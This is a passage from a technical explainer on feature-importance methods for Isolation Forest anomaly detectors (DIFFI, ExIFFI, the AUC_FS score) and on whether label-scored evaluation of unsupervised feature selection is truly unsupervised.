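where h̄(x) is its average path length over all trees and ψ is the number of rows per tree. The quantity c(ψ) is the average path length to expect in a random tree with ψ rows:

c(ψ) = 2H(ψ − 1) − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ

Here H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is roughly ln(k) + 0.577. Dividing by c(ψ) makes scores comparable between forests with different sample sizes. With 256 rows, c is about 10.24, so a row with an average path length of 4 scores 0.76 and one with an average of 12 scores 0.44. A row with exactly the expected path length scores 0.5, and scores close to 1 indicate anomalies. Trees of 256 rows stop at depth 8 because detecting anomalies doesn't require precise scores for normal rows. For rows that still share a leaf at that depth, the standard algorithm adds an estimate of the further splits needed to separate them.

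An Isolation Forest is fast and often works well with its default settings, but its randomness makes it hard to explain. In a random forest, a related method that learns from labeled data, each tree uses splits that improve its predictions, so a feature that appears often is probably useful. An Isolation Forest picks features at random, so how often a feature appears doesn't indicate its importance. But the effect of the splits can differ between features, and since each split uses one feature, it's at least possible to attribute the effect to that feature.

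Hîji shows a drawback of this convenience. Cuts that always run parallel to the axes also pass through empty regions, so the forest gives low anomaly scores to places where there is no data. A later variant, the Extended Isolation Forest, avoids this with slanted cuts. Each slanted cut involves several features, so a method that credits each split to one feature can't be applied to it without changes.

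### The forerunner from 2019

Yang and colleagues scored features by how unevenly their splits divided the data. If a split sends a share p of the rows to the left, its imbalance is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 for an even split and close to 1 when nearly all rows go the same way. An uneven split may mean that the cut has separated an outlier. But a cut near the edge of a feature's range will usually be uneven whatever the data look like, so Yang and colleagues multiply the imbalance by a second quantity:

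−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the position of the cut as a fraction of the feature's range. A cut that separates 1 row from 99 scores 0.92 if it lies halfway along the range, but 0.07 if it lies 1% of the way along.

Yang and colleagues ran the selection test with three types of detector on 14 datasets from ODDS, a public collection for outlier detection. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal point. They compared their ranking of features with rankings by variance, by kurtosis (how heavy the tails of a distribution are) and by the Laplacian Score, which Carletti and colleagues would also use. On the arrhythmia dataset, which has 274 features, detection reached an AUC of 0.8 with the top 15 features of the new ranking, compared with 29 for variance, 33 for the Laplacian Score and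 139 for kurtosis. The Isolation Forest was the best of the three detectors on nine datasets, and by their count the new ranking gave the best result on six of those.

Their main table gives only the best AUC for each ranking over all values of k, which hides much of the difference between the rankings. On the musk dataset, all four rankings reached 1.0 with an Isolation Forest at some value of k. On the ionosphere dataset, the best AUC with an Isolation Forest was slightly higher for kurtosis than for the new ranking, at 0.94 against 0.93. But the new ranking's top feature alone reached 0.83, while the top feature by kurtosis reached only 0.65, a gap that would matter a great deal to someone who could afford only one sensor.

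### How DIFFI scores a feature

DIFFI grew out of an earlier way of measuring feature importance in an Isolation Forest, which Carletti, Masiero and colleagues proposed in *Explainable machine learning in industry 4.0* (2019). The earlier method was meant to help people learn about the anomaly problem, such as the cause of a fault, while the 2020 version is meant to explain one trained forest. Carletti and colleagues designed it only for Isolation Forests, partly to avoid the unrealistic inputs that masking and similar techniques can create.

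DIFFI rests on two hypotheses about what a split on an important feature should do:

- It should help to isolate anomalies near the top of the tree, while normal points sink to the bottom.
- It should divide the anomalies unevenly, and ideally have no effect on the normal points.

For each tree, DIFFI first divides the rows on which the tree was built into flagged and unflagged groups. It does this by applying a threshold to their anomaly scores, calculated from the path lengths in that tree alone. DIFFI uses no true labels, so it also explains any false alarms the detector raises. Using only the tree's own sample keeps the computation small however large the dataset is, and means that the importance scores don't depend on how well the tree handles rows it has never seen.

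Next, DIFFI gives each split an induced imbalance coefficient, λ, calculated separately for the two groups. If all the rows of a group go to the same side, λ is 0. Otherwise one takes the share that went to the larger side and rescales it so that the most even split possible gets 0.5 and a split that isolates a single row gets 1. With 10 flagged rows at a node, the coefficients are:

| Division of 10 flagged rows | Larger share | λ |
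|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rescaling gives the most even split possible a λ of 0.5, whether the number of rows is odd or even. For example, the most even split of 11 rows is 6 and 5, so the larger share is about 0.55, but λ is still 0.5.

DIFFI then follows every row down the tree. At each split on its path, the feature used there receives

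Δ = λ / h

where h is the total path length of that row in that tree. If a flagged row has a path length of 4 and passes through a vibration split with a λ of 0.75, vibration receives about 0.19. On a path of length 8 it would receive about 0.09. The weight depends on the depth at which the row ends up, not on the depth of the split, so all the splits on a path get the same weight. Carletti and colleagues explain that a split may look poor on its own but rearrange the rows so that later splits can isolate them easily. A side effect is that an irrelevant feature gets some undeserved credit when it shares a short path with a relevant one. Over 100 trees this should partly even out, because paths without the relevant feature will tend to be longer.

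DIFFI adds up these amounts for each feature, once over the flagged rows and once over the unflagged rows. Since the forest picks features at random, some will have had more chances to collect credit, so DIFFI divides each total by the number of times the feature appeared on the paths of that group. The importance of a feature is the ratio of the two averages:

importance = (I_O / C_O) / (I_I / C_I)

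I is the total credit and C the count. The subscript O stands for the flagged rows, or predicted outliers, and I for the unflagged rows, or predicted inliers. For two of the pump's sensors, the invented numbers might be:

| | Vibration | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Credit / count, flagged rows | 30 / 150 = 0.20 | 33 / 220 = 0.15 |
| Credit / count, unflagged rows | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 | 110 / 1,100 = 0.10 |
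| Importance | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Flow has the larger total among the flagged rows, 33 against 30, only because the trees happened to use it more often. When we divide each total by the number of times the trees used that feature, vibration scores higher. The ratio widens vibration's lead because flow is better at separating normal rows from each other, which an anomaly detector doesn't need.

Because λ is calculated separately for the flagged rows and the others, a cut that separates the two groups perfectly has a λ of 0 for both. For example, if a cut on vibration sends all flagged rows to the right and all the others to the left, it hasn't divided either group. The cut therefore lowers both of vibration's averages, and its importance could go up or down. This may not matter much when the anomalies are scattered, since further cuts on vibration will separate them from each other. It could matter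 more if the anomalies are similar, as 20 faulty minutes from one worn bearing probably would be.

### Combining several forests

To even out the differences between forests, Carletti and colleagues train several with different random seeds and combine their rankings. Each forest gives a feature of rank r, out of p features, a number of points equal to

1 − log(r) / log(p)

The top feature gets 1 point and the last gets 0. With ten features, second place is worth 0.70, third place 0.52 and ninth place only 0.05. A feature that ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 in five forests gets 1 + 1 + 0.70 + 1 + 0.52, or about 4.22 points. Sorting the features by their totals gives the final ranking.

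The logarithm makes differences near the top count far more than differences near the bottom. This seems right for feature selection, where it hardly matters which of two useless features comes last. It also favours features that often come first over features that consistently rank high. With ten features, one that comes first in four forests and last in the fifth gets 4 points. One that comes second in all five gets about 3.49, even though its average rank is better (2 against 2.8).

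### DIFFI against two feature selectors

A single global ranking let Carletti and colleagues run the selection test. They used six datasets from ODDS and computed the ranking from five forests.

| Dataset | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| satellite | 6,435 | 36 |
| cardio | 1,831 | 21 |
| ionosphere | 351 | 33 |
| lympho | 148 | 18 |
| musk | 3,062 | 166 |
| letter | 1,600 | 32 |

For every k from 1 to one less than the number of features, they trained an Isolation Forest on the top k features. They repeated this 30 times with different seeds and recorded the median F1, using the labels that came with the datasets. The six datasets gave 300 values of k in total, so each ranking required 9,000 forests. This was practical only because training an Isolation Forest takes so little compute.

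The competing rankings came from two established methods for unsupervised feature selection. The older one is due to He, Cai and Niyogi, in *Laplacian Score for Feature Selection*, who started from the observation that data points of the same class are often close together. Their method connects each row to its nearest neighbours and gives each connection a weight, S, which is larger for closer rows. The score of a feature f is

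L = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² Sᵢⱼ / Var(f)

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows i and j. A low score is good. It means that the feature changes little between neighbouring rows but varies a lot over the whole dataset. No model is involved at any point.

In one experiment, He and colleagues grouped face photographs by person without using labels. With photographs of five people, the grouping was 48% accurate using all 1,024 pixels and 85% accurate using the 200 with the best Laplacian Scores, but only 50% accurate using the 200 with the highest variance. They plotted accuracy against the number of features, which is a selection curve, though they didn't call it that.

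Zhao and Liu introduced SPEC (spectral feature selection) in *Spectral Feature Selection for Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*. It also starts from a graph in which similar rows have strong connections. SPEC analyses the graph mathematically to find its main groupings, then favours features whose values follow them. It is a general framework that can produce many selection methods, with or without labels, including the Laplacian Score as a special case. Both methods judge each feature separately, so they can't detect when two good features carry the same information.

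Neither method was designed for anomaly detection. For example, if the pump's temperature rises and falls smoothly every day, neighbouring minutes have similar temperatures and the total variation is large, so temperature could get a very good Laplacian Score. A sensor that is steady except for 20 strange minutes might do worse, even though it is the one that matters for detecting the anomaly. Carletti and colleagues make the general point that features relevant to classification may not be relevant to anomaly detection, and consider this a reason to choose DIFFI.

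DIFFI performed about as well as the other two overall, and consistently better on cardio, ionosphere and musk over a wide range of k. Carletti and colleagues also report that in most cases DIFFI identified the optimal combination of features, the one with the highest median F1. "Optimal" can only mean the best of the combinations they tried, because the musk data, for example, have 166 features and about 9 × 10⁴⁹ possible subsets, and the three rankings together cover at most 495 of them.

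The design probably gave DIFFI some advantage. The final detector was an Isolation Forest, the same type of model that had produced the DIFFI ranking, so features that are especially useful for random cuts would both rank high in DIFFI and improve the final detector. The experiment of Yang and colleagues was broader, with three types of detector. Carletti and colleagues also tuned the final detector's settings for each dataset, using all the features, but left the Laplacian Score and SPEC at their defaults. They justify the defaults by arguing that users without labels have no principled way to tune a selector. This is true, but the experiment doesn't show how well the two methods would do with better settings.

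Carletti and colleagues compared DIFFI with the Laplacian Score and SPEC, two feature selectors that don't use the detector, but not with any other explanation method. The experiment therefore provides evidence that DIFFI is a competitive way to select features for an Isolation Forest, but it doesn't show whether DIFFI explains the forest better than another explanation method would. Carletti and colleagues also reported no random ranking, so it's unclear how much of each curve's height is due to the ranking. On the three datasets where DIFFI had no clear lead, rankings made without the detector did about as well, so a ranking may do well on this test without explaining the detector.

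### Checks with known relevance

Carletti and colleagues checked Local-DIFFI, the version of their method for single data points, on the artificial data and the headlamp glass. It follows one flagged row through all the trees. A single row can't be divided unevenly, so there is no imbalance coefficient, and there are no unflagged rows to compare it with. Each feature on the path receives

Δ = 1/h − 1/h_max

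where h_max is the depth limit. With a limit of 8, a row that a tree isolates after 4 splits gives 0.125 to the feature used at each of those splits, and a row that reaches the limit gives nothing. Without the subtraction, features would get credit even in trees that never isolated the row. The local importance of a feature is its total divided by the number of times it appeared. For the flag at 3:12, vibration would score highly if the trees that used it on that row's path tended to isolate the row early.

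The comparison method was SHAP, a popular technique that works with many types of model. It applies an idea from game theory by treating the features as players who produce the output together. It credits each feature according to how much the output changes, on average, when it is added to different combinations of the others.

Carletti and colleagues trained a forest on 1,000 artificial points, a tenth of which were anomalies. In the two informative features, normal points lay within 3 of the centre and anomalies lay between 4 and 30 from it. The other four features were noise. They then created 300 new anomalies, of which 100 differed only in the first feature, 100 only in the second, and 100 equally in both. For every new anomaly the forest flagged, both Local-DIFFI and SHAP ranked the correct feature or features highest. Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per point, and SHAP 0.221.

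This result is reassuring, but the problem was easy. Many of the training anomalies were several times as far out as any normal point, and the noise features had a standard deviation of only 1. A method that failed here would have a serious flaw, but the test doesn't show how well a successful method would handle subtle anomalies or features with overlapping information.

The glass data contain 213 samples, each described by its refractive index and the concentrations of eight elements. Window glass counted as normal, and glass from containers, tableware and headlamps as anomalous. These data were harder for the forest, whose F1 on the training data was only 0.55. It still flagged 28 of the 29 headlamp samples, and Carletti and colleagues explained those. They had expected barium and aluminium to matter most, and Local-DIFFI ranked these two highest for the vast majority of the samples. SHAP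 also ranked barium first, but for almost all samples it ranked magnesium second. Local-DIFFI was again faster, taking 0.019 seconds per sample against SHAP's 0.109.

They count this as a success for Local-DIFFI, whose explanation agrees better with what is known about headlamps. However, like an expert's list, the expected answer describes the glass rather than the forest. If headlamp glass also differs from window glass in its magnesium content, the forest may have isolated the samples partly by cutting on magnesium, in which case SHAP would have described the forest correctly.

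Brito, Susto and colleagues (2021), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, also compared SHAP and Local-DIFFI, this time on vibration data from rotating machinery with mechanical faults. Their diagnosis procedure uses the ranking of vibration features to identify the type of fault. They chose SHAP because the procedure has to work with whichever anomaly detector a plant uses, and Local-DIFFI works only with the Isolation Forest.

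*Interpretable Anomaly Detection for Knowledge Discovery in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Carletti, Maggipinto and colleagues, 2020) makes the comparison of global rankings that the selection experiment lacked, but with a different kind of test. It compares the 2019 version of DIFFI with permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much the detector's outputs change. The unlabelled sensor data came from a step in chip production that deposits thin layers of material, and covered 25 features and four production recipes. Experts on the process had named nine features as the most important, and the researchers treated this list as a noisy form of ground truth. They judged that both methods agreed well with the list, though DIFFI separated the important features from the others more sharply. The methods differed most clearly in speed. On the largest dataset,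 with 34,716 rows, DIFFI took 0.41 seconds and permutation importance took 272.

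## Can one number compare several explanation methods?

In the first test of DIFFI, readers had to compare selection curves by eye, which is manageable with three rankings and six datasets. Arcudi and colleagues wanted to compare eight rankings on 16 datasets, each in four settings, so they summarised each result in a single score, AUC_FS (Area Under the Curve of Feature Selection). They introduced the score together with ExIFFI, a new method for explaining anomaly detectors of the Isolation Forest family.

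### The gap between two curves

AUC_FS needs two curves for each ranking. For one, the researcher removes the least important feature first, then the next least important, until only the top feature remains. For the other, the researcher starts by removing the most important feature and ends with only the bottom one. The height of both curves is the average precision of a detector that uses the remaining features. The score is the difference between the areas:

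AUC_FS = AUC_M − AUC_L

AUC_M is the area under the curve for keeping the most important features, and AUC_L is the area for keeping the least important. Arcudi and colleagues adapted the idea from Turbé and colleagues' work on time-series classifiers.

They don't give a formula for the areas, but their results suggest one. On data with six features, some of their scores reach 4.74. The gap between the curves is always 0 with all six features and can't exceed 1 with fewer, so trapezoids would give at most 4.5. It seems that they simply added up the gaps. For the invented detector with four features and the ranking A, B, C, D, this gives:

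| Features left | Keeping the top | Keeping the bottom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ABC .78 | BCD .50 | .28 |
| 2 | AB .80 | CD .25 | .55 |
| 1 | A .60 | D .15 | .45 |

The score is 1.28. Reversing the ranking swaps the two curves, so D, C, B, A scores −1.28. Every ranking has a reverse with the opposite score, so the average over all possible rankings is 0. A negative score means the ranking would score higher if reversed.

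A sum can hide large differences between rankings. The ranking A, D, C, B scores .35, slightly more than the .27 for C, A, B, D, but their selection curves showed that it is far better with one sensor and worse with two or three. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel when the two curves of a single ranking cross. The ranking D, A, B, C is informative at two features, where its top two reach .58 and its bottom two reach .48. But its gaps of −.04, .10 and −.05 add up to only .01, about the same as for a ranking with no information.

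The score also grows with the number of features because it isn't divided by that number. In one published comparison, the same method scored 2.18 on a thyroid dataset with six features and 2.26 on the ionosphere dataset with 33, even though the average gap was about 0.44 on the thyroid data and 0.07 on the ionosphere data.

### Slanted cuts

Unlike DIFFI, ExIFFI can explain forests with slanted cuts. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) introduced these cuts to correct the low anomaly scores that an ordinary forest gives to some empty regions. In one of its examples, the data formed two round clusters centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0), and the ordinary forest produced "ghost" clusters around (0, 0) and (10, 10), where cuts through the real clusters cross.

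Hariri and colleagues first tried rotating the data by a random angle for each tree. This helped, but each tree kept its own bias and the forest only averaged these out. They preferred to give every cut a random slope. In the version Arcudi and colleagues use, the algorithm draws a random direction v, a list of one number per feature, and a random threshold for each cut. A row x goes to one side if v·x, the sum of each feature value times its matching number in v, is above the threshold. The anomaly score still depends on the average path length.

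Arcudi and colleagues also propose a variant called EIF+. The extended forest draws its threshold uniformly from the range of the data, so every cut passes between existing points. EIF+ draws the threshold from a normal distribution around the mean of the points, so some cuts fall outside the data. These cuts don't separate any training points, but they can help isolate a new kind of anomaly later.

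ExIFFI divides the credit for a slanted cut between the features. For a row x at a given cut, the credits are

λ(x) = (rows before the cut / rows on x's side) × |v|

where |v| contains the numbers in v without their signs. Suppose a cut has the direction 0.6 for vibration and 0.8 for flow, and separates 10 of 100 rows from the rest. For each of the 10, the ratio is 100/10, so vibration gets 6 and flow gets 8. For the other 90 the ratio is 100/90, and they get about 0.67 and 0.89. A cut along vibration alone would give vibration all the credit, which is how ExIFFI also works on an ordinary Isolation Forest.

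ExIFFI adds up the credits over all cuts and trees, then divides each feature's total by the total weight the cuts gave it, which produces a weighted average of the ratios. For a global ranking, ExIFFI computes this average separately for the flagged and unflagged rows and divides one by the other, as DIFFI does. Unlike DIFFI, it doesn't divide by path length. Arcudi and colleagues argue that dividing by path length would penalise deep cuts twice, because a deep cut has fewer rows to separate and so already can't produce a very large ratio.

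### Eight rankings on sixteen datasets

The experiment used five synthetic datasets with six features each and 11 real datasets with 4 to 33 features. Arcudi and colleagues trained the detectors on all the data in one scenario and only on the normal rows in the other. In each scenario, they calculated AUC_FS with both the extended forest and EIF+, which makes four settings.

Three of the eight rankings came from ExIFFI, applied to an ordinary forest, an extended forest and EIF+. Another three came from the importance scores of random forests, each trained to imitate one of these detectors. The seventh came from DIFFI, applied to the ordinary forest. The last came from ECOD, a detector that checks how far each value lies in the tail of its feature's distribution. SHAP was too slow to include.

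Arcudi and colleagues report that ExIFFI did best on 8 of the 11 real datasets. They set aside the other three, Breastw, Pima and Moodify, because they judged the scores there to be similar and mostly negative. They credited ExIFFI with the remaining eight, apart from a loss to DIFFI on the glass data when the training data included anomalies. Their full results don't entirely match this account. ECOD had the highest score on Pendigits, one of the eight, in three of the four settings. ECOD also came first in three settings on Moodify, a collection of songs labelled by mood, where the scores were not similar but ranged from −3.66 to 4.57.

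With 11 real datasets and four settings, there are 44 comparisons to win:

| Explanation method | Detector explained | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| ExIFFI | Ordinary Isolation Forest | 21 |
| ExIFFI | EIF+ | 6 |
| ExIFFI | Extended Isolation Forest | 5 |
| ECOD | ECOD | 8 |
| DIFFI | Ordinary Isolation Forest | 2 |
| Random forest imitation | All three forests | 2 |

ExIFFI won 32 in total. It had three of the eight entries, so we would expect it to win about 16 or 17 if all entries were equally good. Having three entries therefore doesn't fully explain its lead. But most of its wins came from explaining the ordinary forest, not the extended forests for which Arcudi and colleagues designed it.

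Averaged over all 16 datasets, however, ExIFFI scores higher on the extended forests than on the ordinary one. This is due to a single synthetic dataset, Xaxis, whose anomalies stand out in only one of the six features. ExIFFI applied to the ordinary forest scored between −4.49 and −4.74 on it. Over the other 15 datasets, ExIFFI on the ordinary forest has the highest average in all four settings.

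### How the detector affects the score

Xaxis is difficult for the ordinary forest because the anomalies lie along an axis, inside the bands of low anomaly scores that straight cuts produce. With anomalies in the training data, the ordinary forest's average precision was 0.09, no better than chance, while the extended forest's was 0.97. Arcudi and colleagues conclude that a poor detector leads to a poor explanation.

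This can't be the full explanation, since DIFFI explained the same type of forest and scored 4.73. When only one feature out of six matters, its position in the ranking almost determines the score. The score is about 4.7 if that feature is ranked first, 2.8 if second, −2.8 if fifth and −4.7 if last. DIFFI must have ranked the right feature first and ExIFFI must have ranked it last, although both were explaining a detector that had failed.

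Arcudi and colleagues also report that AUC_FS is strongly correlated with how well the detector works on a given dataset, though they don't give a coefficient. On the wine data, for example, when the training data included anomalies, the extended forest had an average precision of 0.21, and the ranking from ExIFFI on EIF+ had an AUC_FS of 0.12. When they trained on normal rows only, the average precision rose to 0.57 and the AUC_FS to 9.00. About 8% of the wines are anomalies, so a detector that guessed at random would have an average precision of about 0.08. If a detector starts at 0.21, its precision can't fall much further when its best features are removed, so the gap between the curves usually stays small.

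The explanation may also have improved, because ExIFFI computed a new ranking from the better detector. A researcher could separate the effect of the new ranking from that of the better detector by scoring the old and new rankings with the same detector.

The problem is likely to grow as researchers apply the score to more varied detectors. *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (Arcudi, Ferreri and colleagues, 2025) uses AUC_FS to evaluate explanations for a wider family of forests, which can cut the data with spheres, ellipsoids or the output of a random neural network. On Pendigits, average precision was 0.47 for the ordinary forest and 0.02 for the neural network version, about what random guessing would achieve. If each explanation were scored with its own detector, even a perfect explanation of the neural network version would score close to zero.

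### Checking against other measures

Arcudi and colleagues also checked ExIFFI by adding up each row's local importance scores and correlating the sums with the rows' anomaly scores. They reasoned that a sound explanation should give high importance to anomalous rows. Most of the correlations were above 0.9. But such a correlation can't confirm that a feature ranking is right, because the sums don't show which feature received which score. If a method swapped the scores of vibration and flow in every row, the sums and the correlation would stay the same, but the engineer would inspect the wrong part.

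Their comparison with known relevance is more informative. It uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research that rewards putting relevant items near the top. The usual form divides the relevance of the item in position i by log₂(i + 1), sums the results, and divides that total by the highest possible total. On Xaxis, where one feature has relevance 1 and the others 0, a ranking scores 1 if that feature comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and about 0.36 if it comes last.

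Most methods scored 1 or close to it on the five synthetic datasets. The lower scores on Xaxis are largely consistent with the AUC_FS scores. ExIFFI on the ordinary forest and ECOD both scored 0.35, which means they ranked the relevant feature last. DIFFI scored 1 when the training data included anomalies and 0.63 when it did not, consistent with its AUC_FS scores of about 4.7 and 2.8.

The random forest that imitated the ordinary forest has contradictory scores on Xaxis. Its perfect NDCG puts the relevant feature first, but its AUC_FS of about −2.8 puts that feature fifth. The Bisect6D scores are also odd. All six features in that dataset matter equally, so any order is correct and the usual NDCG formula would always give 1, but the published values range from 0.67 to 0.99.

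Bisect6D shows that AUC_FS can be misleading too. The scores there were between −0.12 and 0.21, because no ranking can do much better than its reverse when all the features are equally important. A method that correctly gives them equal importance scores near 0, the same as an uninformative method.

The expected answer isn't fixed even for the glass data, the best-understood real dataset. ExIFFI ranked barium first and potassium second. Arcudi and colleagues had named both as potentially decisive, whereas Carletti and colleagues had expected barium and aluminium. But when Arcudi and colleagues plotted the samples, they found that the headlamp glass had ordinary potassium levels and some of the window glass had unusual ones.

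### Industrial data

*Towards Transparent and Efficient Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes through ExIFFI* (Frizzo, Borsatti and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on three industrial datasets. One is a simulation of a chemical plant, with 52 features. Another records alarms and machine states from packaging machines, with 165 features. The smallest contains water-flow readings from coffee machines, where the anomalies are brews with a reused capsule or no capsule. The packaging data have no labels, so Frizzo and colleagues could calculate AUC_FS only for the other two.

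The comparison included ExIFFI, DIFFI, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP for any type of model) and AcME-AD, which also works with any detector. ExIFFI and AcME-AD did best on the chemical plant data, where KernelSHAP had a negative score. On the coffee data, ExIFFI did best, and both AcME-AD and DIFFI had negative scores. The ranking of ExIFFI's competitors thus depended heavily on the dataset.

KernelSHAP's negative score may be a poor measure of the method itself. KernelSHAP is so slow that Frizzo and colleagues gave it only 2% of the plant data as background and applied it to the 100 most anomalous points. It took 112 seconds to explain one point in that dataset, compared with 0.016 seconds for ExIFFI. KernelSHAP and AcME-AD also produce only local scores, so they had to construct a global ranking from those scores. AUC_FS evaluates the whole procedure, including the choice of points and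 the construction of the ranking.

The score also depends on a setting that users have to guess, the share of rows that ExIFFI flags before comparing them with the unflagged rows. On the plant data, where about 4% of the rows were anomalies, AUC_FS was highest when the assumed share was close to the truth. It was much lower when the assumed share was too small than when it was too large, probably because a small share left ExIFFI with only a handful of flagged rows. The packaging machine data had no labels to check the assumed share of 15% against.

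A high score doesn't identify the cause of a fault either. ExIFFI ranked two measurements highest for the chemical plant. One was the known root cause of the fault, and the other was the temperature of the cooling water leaving a separator, which changes as a consequence. Both help detect the fault, so both deserve a high rank in this test, but an engineer repairing the plant needs to know which one is the cause.

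### Explanations that don't fit into a ranking

AUC_FS uses only the order of the features and ignores their importance scores. A method that gives vibration 0.51 and flow 0.49 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), for example, used ExIFFI to explain a detector of fraudulent payments with 376 features. The top five features together had only about 18% of the total importance, and the rest was spread over roughly 200 others. A ranking of these features would not show whether importance was spread out like this or concentrated in a single feature.

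Ozechi evaluated the explanations by replacing a transaction's top five features with their typical values and measuring how much the anomaly score changed, without retraining the detector. He argues that detection quality and explanation quality are different properties and need to be measured separately. Unlike AUC_FS, his test doesn't use average precision, so it avoids one way in which detection quality affects AUC_FS. However, replacing feature values can create unrealistic inputs.

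Other explanations have no single order. *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (Ceschin, Arrighi and colleagues, 2025) explains a forest as a network of conditions. Each feature has two conditions, such as "TSH above the cut" and "TSH at or below the cut", where TSH is a hormone that controls the thyroid. An arrow from one condition to another shows how often rows satisfied the second straight after the first. The last arrow on each path leads to "Inlier" or "Outlier", depending on how the forest classified the row. The forest picks its cuts at random, so Ceschin and colleagues drop the exact values and keep only the direction. The graph therefore shows that high values lead to "Outlier", but not how high they have to be.

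They give each condition a score:

IOP = (f_inlier − f_outlier) / f_in

Here f_inlier and f_outlier are the weights of the arrows from the condition to the two final labels, and f_in is the total weight of the arrows into the condition. Rows the forest flagged get more weight to make up for their rarity. A negative score means the condition tends to lead to a flag.

On a thyroid dataset with six features, "TSH above the cut" scored −0.24 and "TSH at or below the cut" scored 0.10. A doctor can see from these scores that the forest flags patients with high TSH. A ranking of features would only put TSH first, without showing whether high or low values get flagged.

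Calculating AUC_FS would require reducing each feature's two scores to one, and there are several reasonable ways to do that. Using the lower score gives the order TSH, T3, FTI, TT4, age, T4U (the abbreviations are blood measurements). Using the score furthest from 0 gives TSH, T3, TT4, age, T4U, FTI. FTI is third in one list and last in the other, so the result would depend partly on a choice that has nothing to do with the graph. Ceschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a proper comparison with SHAP and DIFFI. AUC_FS could compare the rankings, but it would leave out the directions and paths that are the main reason for drawing the graph.

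## Is the test still unsupervised if the result is scored with labels?

ExIFFI and DIFFI rank features without labels, but computing AUC_FS requires them. Whether the feature-selection test counts as unsupervised depends on which steps use labels: ranking the features, choosing the settings, choosing the number of features, or scoring the result.

### Where labels can enter

An unsupervised method can't use labels to compute its ranking, but it may use facts that can only be known from the labels. Many selectors first sort the rows into groups, and the user has to set the number of groups. In *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026) compared their selector with nine others, five of which needed this number. They gave those five the true number of classes and count this as information taken from the labels. For an anomaly detector,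 the corresponding fact is the share of anomalous rows, which ExIFFI's users have to guess if they have no labels.

Labels can have more influence when they are used to choose a method's settings. In *Causally-Aware Unsupervised Feature Selection Learning*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tuned every method over a grid of settings and reported the best performance, measured by agreement with class labels. They therefore seem to have used the labels to choose the settings. The grid for their own selector had 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 combinations. Suppose all 294 were equally good in general, and their scores on one dataset differed only by independent luck, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best would still score almost 6 points above the average. Tuning all the methods this way may be fair to the competitors, but it overstates how well any of them would perform for someone without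 labels.

Gula and Bertoldo (2023) produced this kind of leak on purpose in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*. They used a pre-trained neural network to turn photographs of industrial products into lists of numbers, and combined those numbers into new variables called components. They then selected components one at a time, always adding the one that most improved defect detection. When they selected and scored the components on the same test images, fewer than ten components gave nearly perfect detection in seven of the 15 product categories. The selection did not generalise well when they chose components on some defective images and scored them on others.

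Researchers can also use labels to choose k, the number of features to keep. Yang and colleagues did this when they reported only the best AUC for each ranking. Fixing the values of k in advance avoids this, as does averaging over a fixed range of k, as FSDEM does.

F1, average precision and the two usual measures for clustering (grouping similar rows) use labels only to score the result.

### Clustering accuracy and normalised mutual information

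Researchers usually test unsupervised feature selection by running k-means on the selected features and comparing the resulting clusters with the known classes. K-means is a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each row to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres.

The clusters have no names, so clustering accuracy first pairs each cluster with a class, using the one-to-one pairing that makes the most rows match their labels. The score is the share of rows that match.

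Normalised mutual information (NMI) needs no pairing. It measures how much knowing a row's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. The mutual information between the classes L and the clusters C is

MI(L, C) = Σ P(l, c) × log [P(l, c) / (P(l) × P(c))]

where P(l, c) is the share of rows in class l and cluster c, and the sum runs over all combinations. It is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the classes. Dividing it by an entropy, H(L) = −Σ P(l) log P(l), puts the result between 0 and 1. Researchers differ over which entropy to use. *Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection* divides by the larger of H(L) and H(C), whereas Chelly and colleagues divide by their average, which gives a higher score whenever the two differ.

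Suppose 100 minutes of pump data include 80 healthy and 20 faulty ones, and k-means forms two clusters. Here are three invented results, with NMI calculated using the larger entropy:

| First cluster | Second cluster | Clustering accuracy | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 healthy, 5 faulty | 5 healthy, 15 faulty | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 50 healthy, 0 faulty | 30 healthy, 20 faulty | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 64 healthy, 16 faulty | 16 healthy, 4 faulty | 0.68 | 0 |

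In the last row, a fifth of each cluster is faulty, so the clusters contain no information about the faults. Clustering accuracy is still 0.68, almost as high as in the row above, where all the faults are in one cluster. If the NMI were normalized by the average entropy, it would be 0.27 in the middle row instead of 0.24.

### The objection, and what a benchmark can answer

In *Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection*, published in August 2026, Arshad, Rajabinasab and Zimek object to calling this procedure unsupervised. They describe it as "supervised evaluation under an unsupervised downstream task", and they object even to giving k-means the true number of classes. In practice, they argue, unsupervised selectors are meant for data without labels, where this evaluation can't run. They discuss clustering, but a test that scores an anomaly detector by F1 or average precision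 also needs labels.

One reply is that a benchmark can use labels to audit a method without giving the method access to them. If the researchers keep the labels hidden until they have fixed every ranking and setting, the labels can't improve the ranking. The audit then shows whether a method that never had the labels found features that matter for a known distinction, which would be hard to find out any other way. Chelly and colleagues, who include two of the three critics, still scored their selector with labels on 23 datasets in October 2026. They call the selector truly unsupervised because it receives no class information.

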